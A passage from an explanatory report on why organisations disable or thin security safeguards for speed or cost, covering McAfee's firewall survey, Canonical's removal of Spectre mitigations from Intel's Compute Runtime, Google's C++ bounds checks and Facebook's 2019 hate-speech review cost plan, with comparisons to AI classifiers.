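The press also disagreed about what the 31 percent had disabled. John E. Dunn's article in TechCentral.ie attributed the figure to intrusion prevention, while SC Media and Dark Reading attributed it to deep packet inspection. Deep packet inspection is correct. McAfee's announcement lists it as the feature that administrators disabled most often, and the British version of the announcement, in *Performance has priority over security* (Alsop, 2014), gives the 31 percent figure for it.

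Deep packet inspection and intrusion prevention are easy to confuse. Deep packet inspection is a way of reading traffic, and an intrusion prevention system uses the results to block attacks. McAfee listed the two separately on its firewall's data sheet, but its announcement described inspection as preventing intrusions by blocking traffic. Dunn's article also treats the terms as equivalent further down. An administrator who turns off inspection probably loses most of the intrusion prevention as well.

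McAfee had a commercial interest in this result. It sold firewalls, and it said in the same press release that its own model kept one of the highest speeds in Miercom's tests with inspection on. The Miercom document it cited is a report on the McAfee product. A survey in which customers say they disable protection because their firewalls are slow is good advertising for a faster one. But professionals have little reason to admit to a lapse they did not commit, and people outside McAfee found the result familiar. Arlen called it old news, and the market analyst Zeus Kerravala told Channel Daily News that he had done the same when he worked in network administration.

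A later survey suggests that the pressure continued as traffic changed. A firewall can't read encrypted content unless it decrypts it, inspects it and encrypts it again, which takes more processing. In Sophos' *The Achilles heel of next gen firewalls*, 82 percent of respondents agreed that inspecting encrypted traffic was necessary, but only 3.5 percent of organisations did it. Sophos sells firewalls, and it lists performance worries as only one of several reasons for not inspecting the traffic, along with poor policy controls and poor user experience. Even so, the gap is so wide that most of these organisations must have left out a check they believed they needed.

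### The team with the off switch

McAfee's explanation for the behaviour is mainly organisational. Pat Calhoun, who ran its network security business, told Tech Monitor that in larger organisations the network team manages the firewall and often doesn't talk to the security team. He was speaking for a vendor, but Tech Monitor also quoted ESG Research figures, according to which only a third of network and security teams worked together successfully most of the time.

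Infosecurity Magazine's *IT Admins Often Turn off DPI and Other Firewall Features* quotes the McAfee report as describing a "tug-of-war" between security staff, who must keep intruders out, and network staff, who must keep employees and customers productive. Neil Campbell of Dimension Data, a company that installs such systems, said that network staff care about availability and throughput and see their security colleagues as "bumps in the road." Users complain to network staff when the network is slow, but they never find out when a firewall stops an attack.

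The team that heard the complaints could also change the settings. An AI company would have the same setup if it let the team responsible for response times decide whether a classifier runs.

Outside rules did little to protect the features. Arlen's example was the payment card industry's security standard, which retailers must follow to process card payments. He said the standard requires a company to confirm that it has a firewall, but not that the firewall is up to date. A retailer could switch off inspection and still truthfully report that it had a firewall, which Arlen called "malicious compliance." In the terms used for AI safeguards, the rule prevented the firewall's removal but still allowed it to be thinned.

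Campbell suggested that a reseller install a firewall with full protection and enough capacity for three years of growth, with the customer paying in the first year only for the capacity it needed then. Campbell's company stood to sell such contracts, but the idea addresses the cause, because an administrator with spare capacity can leave inspection on without slowing anyone down.

The survey did not compare break-ins at companies that kept inspection on with break-ins at companies that turned it off, so it can't show how much protection companies lost by turning it off. It does record the reason people gave for switching features off, which was speed. Most cases of abandoned safeguards have no such record, because the people involved never wrote down a reason.

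### Spectre, Meltdown and the price of the fixes

In 2018 researchers published a class of attacks that exploited the way processors save time. A processor can carry out instructions far faster than it fetches data from memory. When a program reaches a decision that depends on data still on its way, the processor predicts the outcome and carries on. Engineers call this speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back to the decision. But the data it fetched in the meantime stays in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip.

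The Spectre attack uses those leftovers. Suppose a program keeps a list of 100 items and checks that any position a user asks for is below 100 before reading the item.

1. The attacker sends many valid requests, so the processor comes to predict that the next one will be valid too.
2. The attacker then asks for position 5,000. Before the check finishes, the processor reads whatever is stored there, which might be one character of a password.
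3. Still working ahead, the processor uses that character to choose which of 256 places in memory to load next. (The attacker has to find a program that contains such a step.)
4. The check finishes, and the processor discards the result. The place it loaded is still in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fast one reveals the character.

Meltdown was a more direct attack that let an ordinary program on an affected processor use speculative execution to read kernel memory before the processor enforced the rule against it. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles data from every program, so one malicious program could spy on all the others.

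The fixes slow the processor because they remove some of the shortcuts. Developers countered Spectre by adding instructions that make the processor wait at risky decisions or keep it from predicting certain jumps. They countered Meltdown by hiding most of the kernel's memory from ordinary programs, so the processor must switch between two maps of memory whenever a program makes a request to the kernel. Programs that constantly read files or send network messages make many such requests, so they slow down more than programs that mostly calculate.

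People disagree about how much the security fixes slow programs down. Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, describes the losses as significant. PC Gamer's *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs rob up to 20% of their compute* notes that players saw practically no difference. Both can be right, since they concern different programs.

Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, lets an administrator turn off the kernel's protections against processor flaws by adding "mitigations=off" to the startup settings and restarting the machine. Other settings turn off individual protections. The kernel lists the known flaws and whether it is protecting against each one, so anyone with access to the machine can check. But the administrator doesn't have to give a reason or tell anyone, and the machine looks the same from the outside.

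Some people are careful about where they turn the protections off. A commenter called Gilbert on Schneier's blog reported turning them off on several powerful home computers that run AI models, and seeing gains of up to 30 percent. Those machines have no internet access, and Gilbert left the protections on for a laptop used to browse the web. This makes sense because a Spectre attack usually needs the attacker's code to run on the same machine. A web page can supply such code, while an isolated computer running its owner's programs has few ways to receive it. The protection is therefore worth much more on the laptop, even though turning it off may gain similar speed on both machines.

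### Canonical and Intel remove a layer

Canonical, which develops the Linux system Ubuntu, made a similar decision for its users in 2025. The Intel Compute Runtime, which lets programs run general calculations on Intel's graphics chips, had its own protections against Spectre in addition to those in the kernel. With Intel's agreement, Canonical decided to build the Runtime without its own protections, which made some calculations up to 20 percent faster.

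The gain was narrower than many headlines implied, because it applies only to programs that use the programming interfaces OpenCL or Level Zero, and PC Gamer points out that no game uses either. A 20 percent gain in speed cuts an hour's calculation to 50 minutes, so the protections had been taking up at most about 17 percent of the chip's potential speed, slightly less than PC Gamer's headline suggests.

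In a statement quoted by Schneier, Canonical said that the kernel already dealt with Spectre and that the extra protections in the Runtime "no longer offer enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff." According to the bug report quoted in Fudzilla's *Canonical and Intel scrap GPU mitigations* (2025), the security teams at Canonical and Intel had approved the change and knew of no working attacks. Intel already offered a ready-made version of the software without the protections. Canonical put a test version online so that developers could try the change before it became standard.

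The argument fails for anyone whose kernel lacks the Spectre fixes, and some organisations do run old or modified kernels. Canonical answered that the Runtime displays a clear warning in that case, but it's doubtful that anyone would read it on an unattended server. Canonical's statement also covers only modified kernels without the fixes, and doesn't mention up-to-date kernels whose protections an administrator has switched off for speed. That administrator might assume that other software on the machine has its own protections, while Canonical assumes that the kernel's are on. Rasmussen described the same pattern in industrial accidents.

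Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, agreed with the trade-off but for a different reason. He argued that Spectre attacks are hard to get working and rarely yield useful data, and wrote, "There are way easier ways to attack systems." That would be a reason to drop the protections even if the kernel had none of its own. Canonical's claim was more modest and easier to defend, because the kernel's protections would stay in place.

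Several of Schneier's readers objected. Clive Robinson, a frequent commenter, replied that the judgment assumes researchers have already found all the attacks of this kind, when they have kept finding new ones since 2018. Another reader wrote that he knew of no real attacks and no serious effort to find any, and Robinson answered, in effect, that people who don't look can't know. His point is fair, because a Spectre attack only reads data and a victim may never notice it. The absence of known attacks is therefore less reassuring than it would be for ransomware, which victims notice when they receive the ransom demand.

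LinuxSecurity's *The Security vs. Speed Dilemma* raises more practical concerns. Security engineers build overlapping layers because any one of them may have a hole, and the kernel's protections could too. Canonical also packages the software differently from Intel, so the experience of Intel's users may not fully carry over. LinuxSecurity recommends that hospitals, financial firms and others with sensitive data think hard before accepting the change. Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations* also warns that the change could allow unknown attacks.

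### Slow progress through Ubuntu's versions

The change reached users more slowly than the headlines suggested. Canonical engineer Shane McKee (2025) prepared it in May for Ubuntu 25.10, due that October, and it entered testing on 6 June. McKee's equivalent changes for Ubuntu 25.04 and then 24.04 entered a testing queue two hours apart on 2 July. Schneier wrote in a headline that day that Ubuntu had disabled the protections, but people using the standard software in the released versions still had them.

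Timo Aaltonen (2025) made the same change on 14 August in Debian, the Linux system on which Ubuntu is based, and brought Debian's version into Ubuntu 25.10 a day later. No reversal appears in the change notes for two Debian versions from December 2025, or in those by Aaltonen (2026) for the February version that Ubuntu 26.04 adopted. Gentoo, a Linux system whose users compile their own software, lets each user choose whether to make the change.

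Ubuntu 24.04 is a long-term version, which companies tend to keep for years. The change for 24.04 was still in the testing queue in April 2026, nine months after entering it, according to Launchpad's *intel-compute-runtime package in Ubuntu*. Ubuntu developers have also drawn up a plan to move 24.04 to the newer graphics software from 25.10, which would bring the change along with many others, but they warn that such a large update may replace known problems with new ones. The users most likely to have valuable data on their machines therefore kept the extra layer longest, though probably because of slow release procedures rather than any decision about their risk.

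### Was the protection worth keeping?

Canonical's decision weakened its defences only if the removed layer stopped something the kernel doesn't, and a speed test can't show whether it did. If the kernel blocks everything that the Runtime's protections blocked, users have the same security with less overhead, and the change belongs with the more efficient rebuilds.

The public evidence favours the first reading without proving it. Two security teams approved the change, including the team at Intel, which makes the chips and wrote the software. Intel's own users had run the software without the protections, for years according to LinuxSecurity, and nobody had reported an attack. Canonical also ran conformance tests, but these check whether programs still calculate correctly, not whether they resist an attacker. Trying to attack the software with the protections on and off would have made the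 case stronger. Still, the decision looks reasonable, and the evidence for it is far better than any McAfee's respondents offered for theirs.

Canonical could make the case for switching off the protections because the slowdown they caused had become measurable. The Runtime's protections were spread through the program, and no log or bill listed them separately. Fudzilla reports that even Michael Larabel, who tests Linux performance at the website Phoronix, had not realised that they slowed the software so much. AleksandarK calls the slowdown a "hidden cost" in *Intel GPUs Gain 20% Performance by Disabling Security Mitigations*. It came to light through the build option NEO_DISABLE_MITIGATIONS, which tells the compiler to leave the protections out. An engineer can build the software both ways, run the same calculation on each version and attribute the difference in time to the protections.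 Google adopted bounds checks in its C++ code after measuring how much they slowed it, so such a measurement can also support adopting a safeguard.

Firewall features can also be switched on and off, and Miercom used this to measure the slowdown they cause. In both cases the slowdown could be measured, but nobody measured the benefit of the protection. The procedures for removing it differed. Canonical's engineers had to propose the change in public and get approval from security staff, whose job was to ask what the protection was for. A network administrator could clear a checkbox after a few complaints, and the security team might not hear of it.

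The public record also makes the decision easier to undo. McKee's change notes give the number of the bug report that explains the reasoning, so if someone discovers an attack on the Runtime, engineers can see why the protection was removed and restore it with the same build option. By contrast, an administrator who inherits a firewall may be unable to tell whether a predecessor disabled inspection for good reason, by mistake, or as a temporary measure during a busy period.

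But a well-documented decision is also easy to copy. Developers of NixOS, another Linux system, also built the Runtime without the protections. In a copy of their code on a server at ORNL, a US national laboratory, they justify this with a short comment that the kernel already handles Spectre and a link to Ubuntu's bug report. Any mistake in Canonical and Intel's review would therefore affect NixOS users too.

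## Google's C++ bounds checks, adopted once their cost was measured

Google's engineers expected bounds checks, which stop a common kind of software attack, to slow their C++ programs too much for everyday use. When they measured the slowdown across the company's servers, it averaged 0.3 percent. By late 2024, Google had made the checks standard in the software behind Search, Gmail and YouTube. Measuring the slowdown helped the checks gain acceptance, unlike in the firewall case, where administrators gave up protection after noticing a downside.

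### Reading past the end of a list

C++ programs often keep data in a numbered list called a vector. If a vector holds 100 prices and the program asks for item 5,000, a bounds check compares that number with the length of the list and stops the program:

```
if (i >= prices.size()) stop;   // the bounds check
return prices[i];
```

Without the first line, the program reads whatever is at that place in memory, so an attacker who can choose the number may be able to read passwords without a technique as complex as Spectre. If the program writes to the list, the attacker may be able to overwrite data that controls what the program does next. According to Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024), such errors made up 40 percent of the memory errors that attackers exploited between July 2014 and December 2023, though Google could not classify 11 percent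 of the cases.

Java, Python, Go and Rust check bounds by default, but C++ usually doesn't. Even some of its newer features leave out similar checks. *Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale* (Dionne, Rebert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of std::optional, a container for a value that may be missing, which lets a program use the value without checking that it exists.

C++ programmers choose the language for speed, and a bounds check can run billions of times without ever failing, so it can easily seem wasteful. In *Safety at Scale*, a talk about Google's C++ code, Yasuda (2025) recalls that the engineers there also thought the checks would add too much overhead to production software, which serves real users.

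The engineers' expectations may once have been right, but the performance overhead had fallen before Google measured it. Yasuda credits several developments. Compiler developers had improved how they handle bounds checks because some languages always use them, and Apple had contributed a fast implementation to libc++, the version of the C++ standard library that Google uses.

The library's designers also kept the overhead low by limiting which checks run in production. In *[RFC] Hardening in libc++*, they proposed a basic production mode with only the checks that prevent memory-safety bugs, and left slower checks to a debugging mode. The checks protect vectors and other standard containers, but not the raw pointers that C++ programs also use to reach memory. Google's code has roughly 10 million pointer declarations by Yasuda's count, so the checks, which add 0.3 percent overhead, provide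 only part of the protection Google wants.

### Measuring a third of one percent

A slowdown of 0.3 percent is hard to detect. If a program's running time varies by 2 percent between runs, an engineer needs about 800 runs of each version to estimate the difference with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points.

Very large companies can get enough data from their ordinary operations to measure small effects on performance. In fleet-wide profiling, software on the servers interrupts running programs at random moments and records which code each one is running. The share of samples taken in a piece of code estimates its share of all processor time. If some code takes 0.3 percent of the time, a thousand samples would include about three from it, but chance could easily make that one or six. A million samples would include about 3,000, give or take 55. Bounds checks are scattered through every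 program, so engineers also have to compare versions built with and without them. Google's post describes extensive performance evaluations before release and close monitoring afterwards, but doesn't name the tools used to measure the 0.3 percent.

An average can also hide large differences. If one service uses 1 percent of a company's computing and slows down by 20 percent, while everything else slows down by 0.1 percent, the average slowdown is still about 0.3 percent. *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance* (2026) compared Rust programs with and without bounds checks. Its timings show that the checks made matrix multiplication take 11 percent longer on an AMD processor and 22 percent longer on an Intel one, and made one version of merge sort, a sorting method, take about 37 percent longer on both. Other programs in the study slowed down little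 or not at all. These were small benchmarks in Rust, not C++, but they explain why a programmer who had tested one tight loop might distrust Google's average.

dist1ll and Carruth debated another objection on the social network Mastodon. The programmer dist1ll suggested that the checks might look cheap because Google's code was already slow for other reasons. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data, for instance, can do a little extra work at almost no cost. Chandler Carruth of Google replied that a fairly small number of very busy services dominate the figure, and that large teams do nothing but remove inefficiencies from them. If so, the average reflects code in which a slowdown would be easy to notice, though it doesn't rule out larger losses in smaller services.

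Measurement also helped Google make the checks more efficient. Its engineers found one unnecessary check, and removing it cut the overhead from 0.35 to 0.30 percent. In a fleet of a million servers, that would free the equivalent of 500.

Profile-guided optimization also helped. The compiler uses a record of which parts of a program run most often to arrange the machine code. A bounds check almost always passes, so the compiler can move the instructions for a failed check out of the normal path. Yasuda says this made a "big difference," while Google's post says the overhead is minimal even without it. Neither gives a fleet-wide figure without the technique, so a company that doesn't use it should probably expect an overhead somewhat above 0.3 percent.

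### What the checks found

Google introduced the checks in stages, starting in late 2022 with development versions of its software, then moving to pre-release testing, a few live services and, in 2024, its whole infrastructure. One reason for caution was that a failed check stops the program, so an error that had corrupted data unnoticed for years could now crash a service.

Those crashes also gave Google a record of the checks' benefit. The checks had uncovered more than 1,000 bugs by November 2024, some of them over a decade old. Yasuda reports about 1,000 bugs at each of three stages, while Google's post mentions hundreds during testing. The two accounts are compatible because Yasuda gives only orders of magnitude, but "more than 1,000" is the safer total. Google also projects that the checks will prevent 1,000 to 2,000 new bugs a year at its current rate of C++ development.

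There is less direct evidence that the checks stop attacks. They disrupted one exercise in which Google's security staff played the attackers, and Google believes they would have stopped an earlier exercise. Google has not reported that the checks stopped a real attack.

Google also saw a 30 percent fall in segmentation faults, which are crashes that occur when a program tries to use memory it is not allowed to access. It attributes the fall to bugs its engineers found and fixed. This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and part of the fall may come from relabelling, because a failed bounds check often stops a program with a different error code. The bug fixes are a real benefit even if some of the remaining crashes were only relabelled.

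With both figures, Google could weigh the checks' cost against their benefit, which most owners of safeguards can't do. If its C++ services cost $10 billion a year to run, a figure invented for illustration, the checks would cost $30 million a year, or $15,000 to $30,000 for each bug they prevent. Many bugs do less damage than that, but one that lets an attacker into Gmail could do far more, and memory corruption can take engineers weeks to trace. Google acknowledges in its post that the rollout took "a substantial commitment of computing resources," but doesn't say whether each team paid its share from its own budget.

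### Who has to make the case

LLVM's *Hardening Modes* documentation says that libc++, the library LLVM maintains, has no checks enabled by default. A company gets them only if it, or whoever supplies its compiler, turns them on, so someone who wants the checks has to argue for them. At Google, that meant convincing the owners of about 100,000 services. Yasuda describes the challenge as explaining "through measurement" why the checks made sense despite the extra crashes and overhead.

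Once Google made the checks the default, a team that objected had to opt out and needed a reason to do so. Sutter (2026), in *Poll*, quotes the final count from Dionne and colleagues' article, which found that only five services opted out entirely, because of concerns about reliability or performance. That is about one in 20,000. Programmers can also skip the check for a single operation, and Google's code does so in just seven places. The security team made all seven exceptions itself, to recover speed in code that was correct but hard for the compiler to analyse.

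Many owners of the 100,000 services probably never noticed the decision, and leaving a default alone takes no effort, so the small number of exceptions doesn't prove that they agreed with it. The busiest services are better evidence because their teams constantly look for wasted computing and would have had good reason to complain.

Google also keeps track of its exceptions, so its engineers can revisit them, and they are working to eliminate the last five. A team with a real speed problem can exempt a single operation instead of switching off every check. If teams had been forced to choose between keeping every check and having none, more services might have opted out.

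Varlamov and Dionne (2025), in *Standard library hardening*, proposed adding bounds checks to the C++ standard, citing their experience of deploying them widely. The standards committee agreed to include them in the next version, C++26. That version also has a general setting for checks, called "observe," which lets a program report a failed check and then carry on. With that setting, the bounds checks would still run and log failures, but the program would go on to make the dangerous access. In November 2025, the committee adopted a paper arguing that library hardening should not use "observe" (Sutter, 2025, *Trip report*).

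C++26 is late. It failed its first international approval vote, mainly because of objections to a broader feature called contracts. Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done (again)!*, expects a second vote on the version that the committee completed in November 2026. Companies don't have to wait, because all three major versions of the standard library already offer their own hardening modes (Dargo, 2026, *C++26*).

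### A related check that stayed expensive

Google's engineers also face use-after-free errors, a second kind of dangerous memory error that takes more computing resources to catch. In these errors, a program releases a piece of memory and later uses it again, when it may hold something else. A bounds check doesn't catch this because the position is still within bounds, even though the memory has been released.

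Programs can check for this while they run, but Yasuda reports that the methods still have several times the overhead of bounds checking. In *Memory Safety at Scale*, Rebert (2026) quotes an estimate that programs built with Fil-C, a compiler that adds such protection, take "between 1x and 4x as many cycles." At the upper end, the same work would take four times the processor time.

Yasuda's team instead used an analysis that looks for these errors when a programmer compiles the code, so it doesn't slow the finished program. The team fixed about 1,000 existing errors and then made the compiler reject new ones by default. But the analysis catches only the simpler cases, and Yasuda estimates it would have prevented about 17 percent of the use-after-free errors Google had detected in production. In April 2026 Rebert still listed this type of error as the remaining gap.

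The two cases involve the same company, the same programming language and many of the same engineers. They suggest that Google's skill at measurement doesn't lead it to keep a safeguard regardless of overhead. An overhead of 0.3 percent removed an objection to bounds checks, but when the overhead was several times higher, the team looked for a safeguard that would slow programs less, even though it covered less.

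### Comparing bounds checks with AI classifiers

Bounds checks add far less overhead than many AI safeguards. A safeguard with the same 0.3 percent overhead would cost $300 a month for the assistant in the worked example, compared with $20,000 for the classifier. Even the built-in check in *PGuard* has roughly 6 to 12 times the relative overhead of bounds checks, although AI laboratories have found ways to make their classifiers add much less.

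A failed bounds check is also easier to interpret than a blocked chatbot reply. A program that reads past the end of a vector has a bug, so the check was correct. A classifier also blocks some legitimate requests, and people may disagree about whether a particular block was correct.

Google's developers benefited directly from the required checks. They had fewer unexplained crashes, and errors that had been hard to trace now stopped the program at the faulty line. An AI product team benefits less from a classifier that protects a stranger from a scam. Google's experience shows that people may accept visible overhead when it is small and they can see the benefit. This doesn't refute the argument that visible overhead leads to cuts, because that argument assumes the benefit stays hidden.

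Few companies have Google's tools for measuring computing costs, but other companies can still measure the effect of a classifier that slows an assistant substantially. If the classifier adds 20 percent to the assistant's running time, and the time varies by 2 percent between runs, ten runs with it and ten without are enough to estimate the slowdown to within about one percentage point. Google's count of bugs is harder to copy. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is a graded trial in shadow mode before anyone decides whether to make it the default.

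## Facebook's plan to cut the cost of reviewing hate speech

Google kept a safeguard after measuring its cost, but in 2019 a Facebook employee broke down the cost of a safeguard against hate speech to find parts of it to cut. The safeguard consisted mostly of contract workers around the world, who read posts that users had reported or software had flagged as hate speech and decided whether each one broke the rules.

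The employee's note, "Cost control: a hate speech exploration," is dated 6 August 2019. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission with thousands of pages of other internal documents, and a group of news organisations obtained the redacted versions given to Congress. Most of what outsiders know about the note comes from quotations in the press. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Gizmodo's public index of the documents by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, has no entry under the note's title. Harvard's FBarchive, which holds more than 800 of the documents according to GIJN, may have a copy.

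### Where the money went

Hate speech was "clearly the most expensive problem" in the moderation budget, according to a leaked document quoted in Thalen's *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down*. Reviewers handled more posts of other kinds, but reviewing hate speech required speakers of local languages all over the world.

The note contained no dollar amounts, according to Thalen. *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team* (Aryan, Mukul and Singh) gives the figure of more than $2 million a week, or about $104 million a year, which apparently comes from an earlier document called the "Hate 2019 H1 capacity reduction plan." Thirteen weeks of hate speech review cost only about 0.15 percent of Facebook's revenue for the second quarter of 2019, which was $16.9 billion according to Rappler (2019). But the people running the review were overspending their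 own budget.

The author first split the cost by what had prompted the review. Reactive work, which starts when a user complains, took 74.9 percent. Proactive work, which starts when Facebook's own systems flag a post, took 25.1 percent. Within the reactive share, 80.56 percent went on enforcing the hate speech rules, presumably by reviewing user reports, and 10.94 percent on appeals from users whose content had been flagged. Applying these percentages to $2 million a week gives a rough budget:

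| Type of review | Share of total cost | Approximate weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | 60% | $1,207,000 |
| Appeals | 8% | $164,000 |
| Other reactive work | 6% | $127,000 |
| Proactive detections | 25% | $502,000 |

The author listed three ways to cut the cost: review fewer user reports, fewer proactive detections or fewer appeals. To cut the total by 15 percent using only one of these, Facebook would have had to cut its spending on user reports by a quarter or its spending on proactive detections by 60 percent. Ending appeals altogether would have saved only 8 percent.

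User reports also looked like poor value. According to Rosen (2019), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition*, the previous report showed that Facebook had found 68 percent of removed hate speech before anyone reported it. If the costs and removals cover roughly the same period, a removal that began with a user report cost about six times as much in review as one that began with a software flag. This comparison makes the software look cheaper than it was, because review costs exclude the cost of its engineers and computers. Software also tends to find the easy cases, such as copies of posts that reviewers have already removed.

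A second breakdown, by language, showed that the English-speaking market accounted for 37.69 percent of the spending. The author saw an obvious way to "do the same work but more cheaply" there, which might have lowered the bill without reducing the number of posts reviewed. However, the author described this as mainly a matter of workforce management, with long lead times and many variables outside the team's control. The three changes the team could make sooner all involved reviewing less.

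### A target of 15 percent, then more

The earlier plan aimed to cut the dollar cost of hate speech review by 15 percent, or about $300,000 a week, by the end of June 2019. It is unclear whether Facebook met that target. The August author wrote that in the first half of the year the team had worked to take more action "while maintaining the same levels of capacity." Costs could still have fallen if each hour of review became cheaper, but no published figure shows that they did.

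In August the author went further, writing that "we need to cut a significant amount of our current capacity" to fund new initiatives. The published quotations don't identify these initiatives, so the money may have been meant for better hate speech detection or something unrelated.

"Everyone understands that the cost reductions are coming no matter what we do," the author wrote. Hate speech enforcement would often be cut first because much of it relied on "overflow capacity," which seems to mean time reviewers had left over from other work. The team's costs were visible, but it had no secure claim to some of its reviewers. The author then asked how far Facebook could cut without eliminating its ability to review user reports and do proactive work. That is a very low standard, since a company can keep the ability to review reports while reviewing hardly any of them.

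### Making complaints harder

Some of the proposed savings depended on users complaining less. Thalen lists "adding friction to the appeals process" as one option, and Aryan and colleagues quote a suggestion that users should "be more thoughtful" before asking for another review. The author also suggested ignoring user reports that seemed "benign."

In a May 2019 note, "Maximizing the Value of Human Review," Facebook had already announced similar steps for reports, according to Platformer's *The tier list*. Users would face new hurdles when reporting hate speech, and Facebook would automatically close reports, without resolving them, if few people had seen the post or the reported problem wasn't severe. The note's author argued that reviewers could use the time to look for worse violations. The same author also wrote that the company was "clearly running ahead" of its budget for contract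 reviewers and would have to reduce capacity by improving efficiency and not replacing people who left.

These steps are a form of thinning, because the report button stays on the screen while fewer complaints reach a reviewer. Facebook could have reviewers read a sample of the automatically closed reports to see what it was missing. But when friction makes a user give up halfway through a form, there is little to sample, and the fall in complaints could be mistaken for a fall in hate speech.

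In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram put unnecessary steps in the way of users reporting illegal content. According to Slaughter and May, it also found that users apparently can't give explanations when they appeal. Facebook's parent company, called Meta since 2021, denies breaking the law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The finding concerns these systems as they were years after the 2019 savings plan, and doesn't show that the plan led to their design.

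### Is one report in four a poor result?

Aryan and colleagues write that Facebook took action on "at best 25%" of the content that users reported. Similarly, according to the May note, reviewers found no violation in 75 percent of hate speech reports, so someone looking for savings would see three out of four of those reviews as wasted.

Reviewers found hate speech in up to one in four user reports, which is a good rate for something so rare. In 2020 Facebook estimated that 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views were of hateful content (Fortune, 2020), so a reviewer who checked views at random would have found it about once in 950 tries. The comparison is rough, since one figure counts views and the other counts reports from a year earlier, but even with a large error, reviewing user reports would find hate speech far more often than random checks. If a review cost $1, a figure invented for illustration,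 and one in four led to a removal, reviewing user reports would break even at $4 of harm prevented per removal.

The 25 percent is also an average, and a company deciding which reports to ignore needs to know how many of those particular reports are justified. Suppose 1,000 reports include 250 real violations. Ignoring 400 reports at random would miss about 100 violations. If software could pick out 400 reports of which only one in 20 was justified, ignoring those would save as much work and miss 20. The plan to ignore "benign" reports could have been sensible if Facebook was able to recognise them, but none of the published quotations says what share of those reports were justified.

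The May criteria were cruder. As Platformer describes them, a low view count was enough to close a report, even if the problem was severe. The reports closed this way could include one about a threat in a small group, or one about a post that hadn't spread yet.

The 25 percent figure also depends on reviewers being right. Gizmodo's *Facebook Struggles to Stop Hate Speech and Will Continue to Do so* quotes an employee who wrote in September 2019 that with hate speech "it is easy both to miss things and to have false positives," so some of the reports that reviewers rejected must have been justified. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes a field test in which researchers reported 100 posts that they had judged to be hate speech under international standards and that had already been online for a month. Facebook accepted three of the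 reports. When the researchers appealed the 89 rejections, it accepted about 13 of the appeals. The appeals led to more removals than the initial reports did, so a company that reviews fewer appeals also catches fewer of its own mistakes.

Many of the rejections in Myanmar arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may have closed these reports automatically to keep a backlog down, perhaps because it lacked staff or computing power. The group says it can't establish this.

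Facebook still had a reasonable case for moving money away from user reports. The same September 2019 post cited company estimates that Facebook acted on only about 2 percent of the hate speech on its platform, and reviewing more complaints was unlikely to close a gap that large. Complaints also missed whole communities, because serial offenders often joined like-minded groups that users rarely reported, according to a 2020 internal report described by Daily Maverick.

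But software can take over only in languages that have a classifier. According to Platformer, Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia, and an undated internal study of India found that without Hindi and Bengali classifiers, much of the harmful content was never flagged. In those languages, reviewing fewer user reports would have left Facebook with few other ways to find hate speech.

### Meta's denial and what is known to have happened

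Meta rejected the press's reading of the note. "This document does not advocate for any budget cuts to remove hate speech," a spokesperson told reporters, adding that the company had made no such cuts. The spokesperson said that Meta's teams had spent more hours on hate speech every year, and that the note was about removing more of it by working more efficiently, something every company regularly considers. Meta also said it had built technology to find, prioritise and remove harmful content, and had hired more people with language and country expertise over the previous two years. It said they were among more than 40,000 people working on safety and security, including reviewers in over 70 languages.

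The denial is hard to reconcile with what the author wrote about cutting capacity, but it may be literally true. If Facebook moved money from contract reviewers to engineers building classifiers, the budget for removing hate speech might not have fallen, and total hours might have risen, while fewer people read users' complaints. Knowing how much Meta spends on review each year would help settle the question. The Indian Express asked Meta for that figure and how it had changed since 2019, but Meta didn't answer.

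Some of the plan seems to have gone ahead. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported that in 2019 Facebook cut the time its reviewers had for users' hate speech complaints and reduced the number of complaints, relying more on AI instead. ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%* notes that the company's response to the Journal didn't address the claim that it had done this to save money.

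| Measure | Status in the 2019 documents | What is known to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cut review costs by 15% by mid-2019 | Target | No published cost figure |
| Cut capacity to fund new initiatives | Proposed in August | The Journal reported less reviewer time for complaints; Meta denies budget cuts |
| Add hurdles to reporting and close some reports automatically | Announced in May | The Journal reported fewer complaints |
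| Review fewer proactive detections | Proposed in August | Unknown |
| Add friction to appeals | Proposed in August | Unknown |

Employees also told the Journal that the change had made Facebook's technology look better than it was. The company published a proactive rate, the share of removed content that it had found before a user reported it. If Facebook removes 100 posts, 68 found by software and 32 through user reports, the rate is 68 percent. If it then reviews fewer reports and removes only 16 posts because of them, the rate rises to 81 percent, even though the software still finds only 68 posts.

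The real rate rose from 68 to 80 percent in 2019, but the employees' explanation can't account for all of the increase. Rosen reported that the total amount of hate speech removed also rose, so the amount Facebook found proactively and removed must have grown by at least 18 percent. That spring, Facebook had begun to delete some posts automatically, mainly near-copies of posts that reviewers had already removed.

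Facebook had a better measure, prevalence, which is the share of views that contain hate speech. It estimates this by sampling what people see, so discouraging complaints doesn't improve the figure. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, put it at about 5 views in 10,000 and attributed much of the fall to improved AI. He also acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing." The fall is evidence for Meta's side, though a worldwide average is weak evidence about languages without classifiers. Facebook first published the prevalence of hate speech in late 2020, more than a year after its staff had worked out the cost of reviewing hate speech to a hundredth of a percent.

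### AI takes over the reviewing

Meta has since gone much further in replacing reviewers. In June 2026 it said that AI did half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The change was part of a wider effort to cut costs and could save billions of dollars a year, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Chinese in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Human review of some kinds of content could fall by more than 90 percent.

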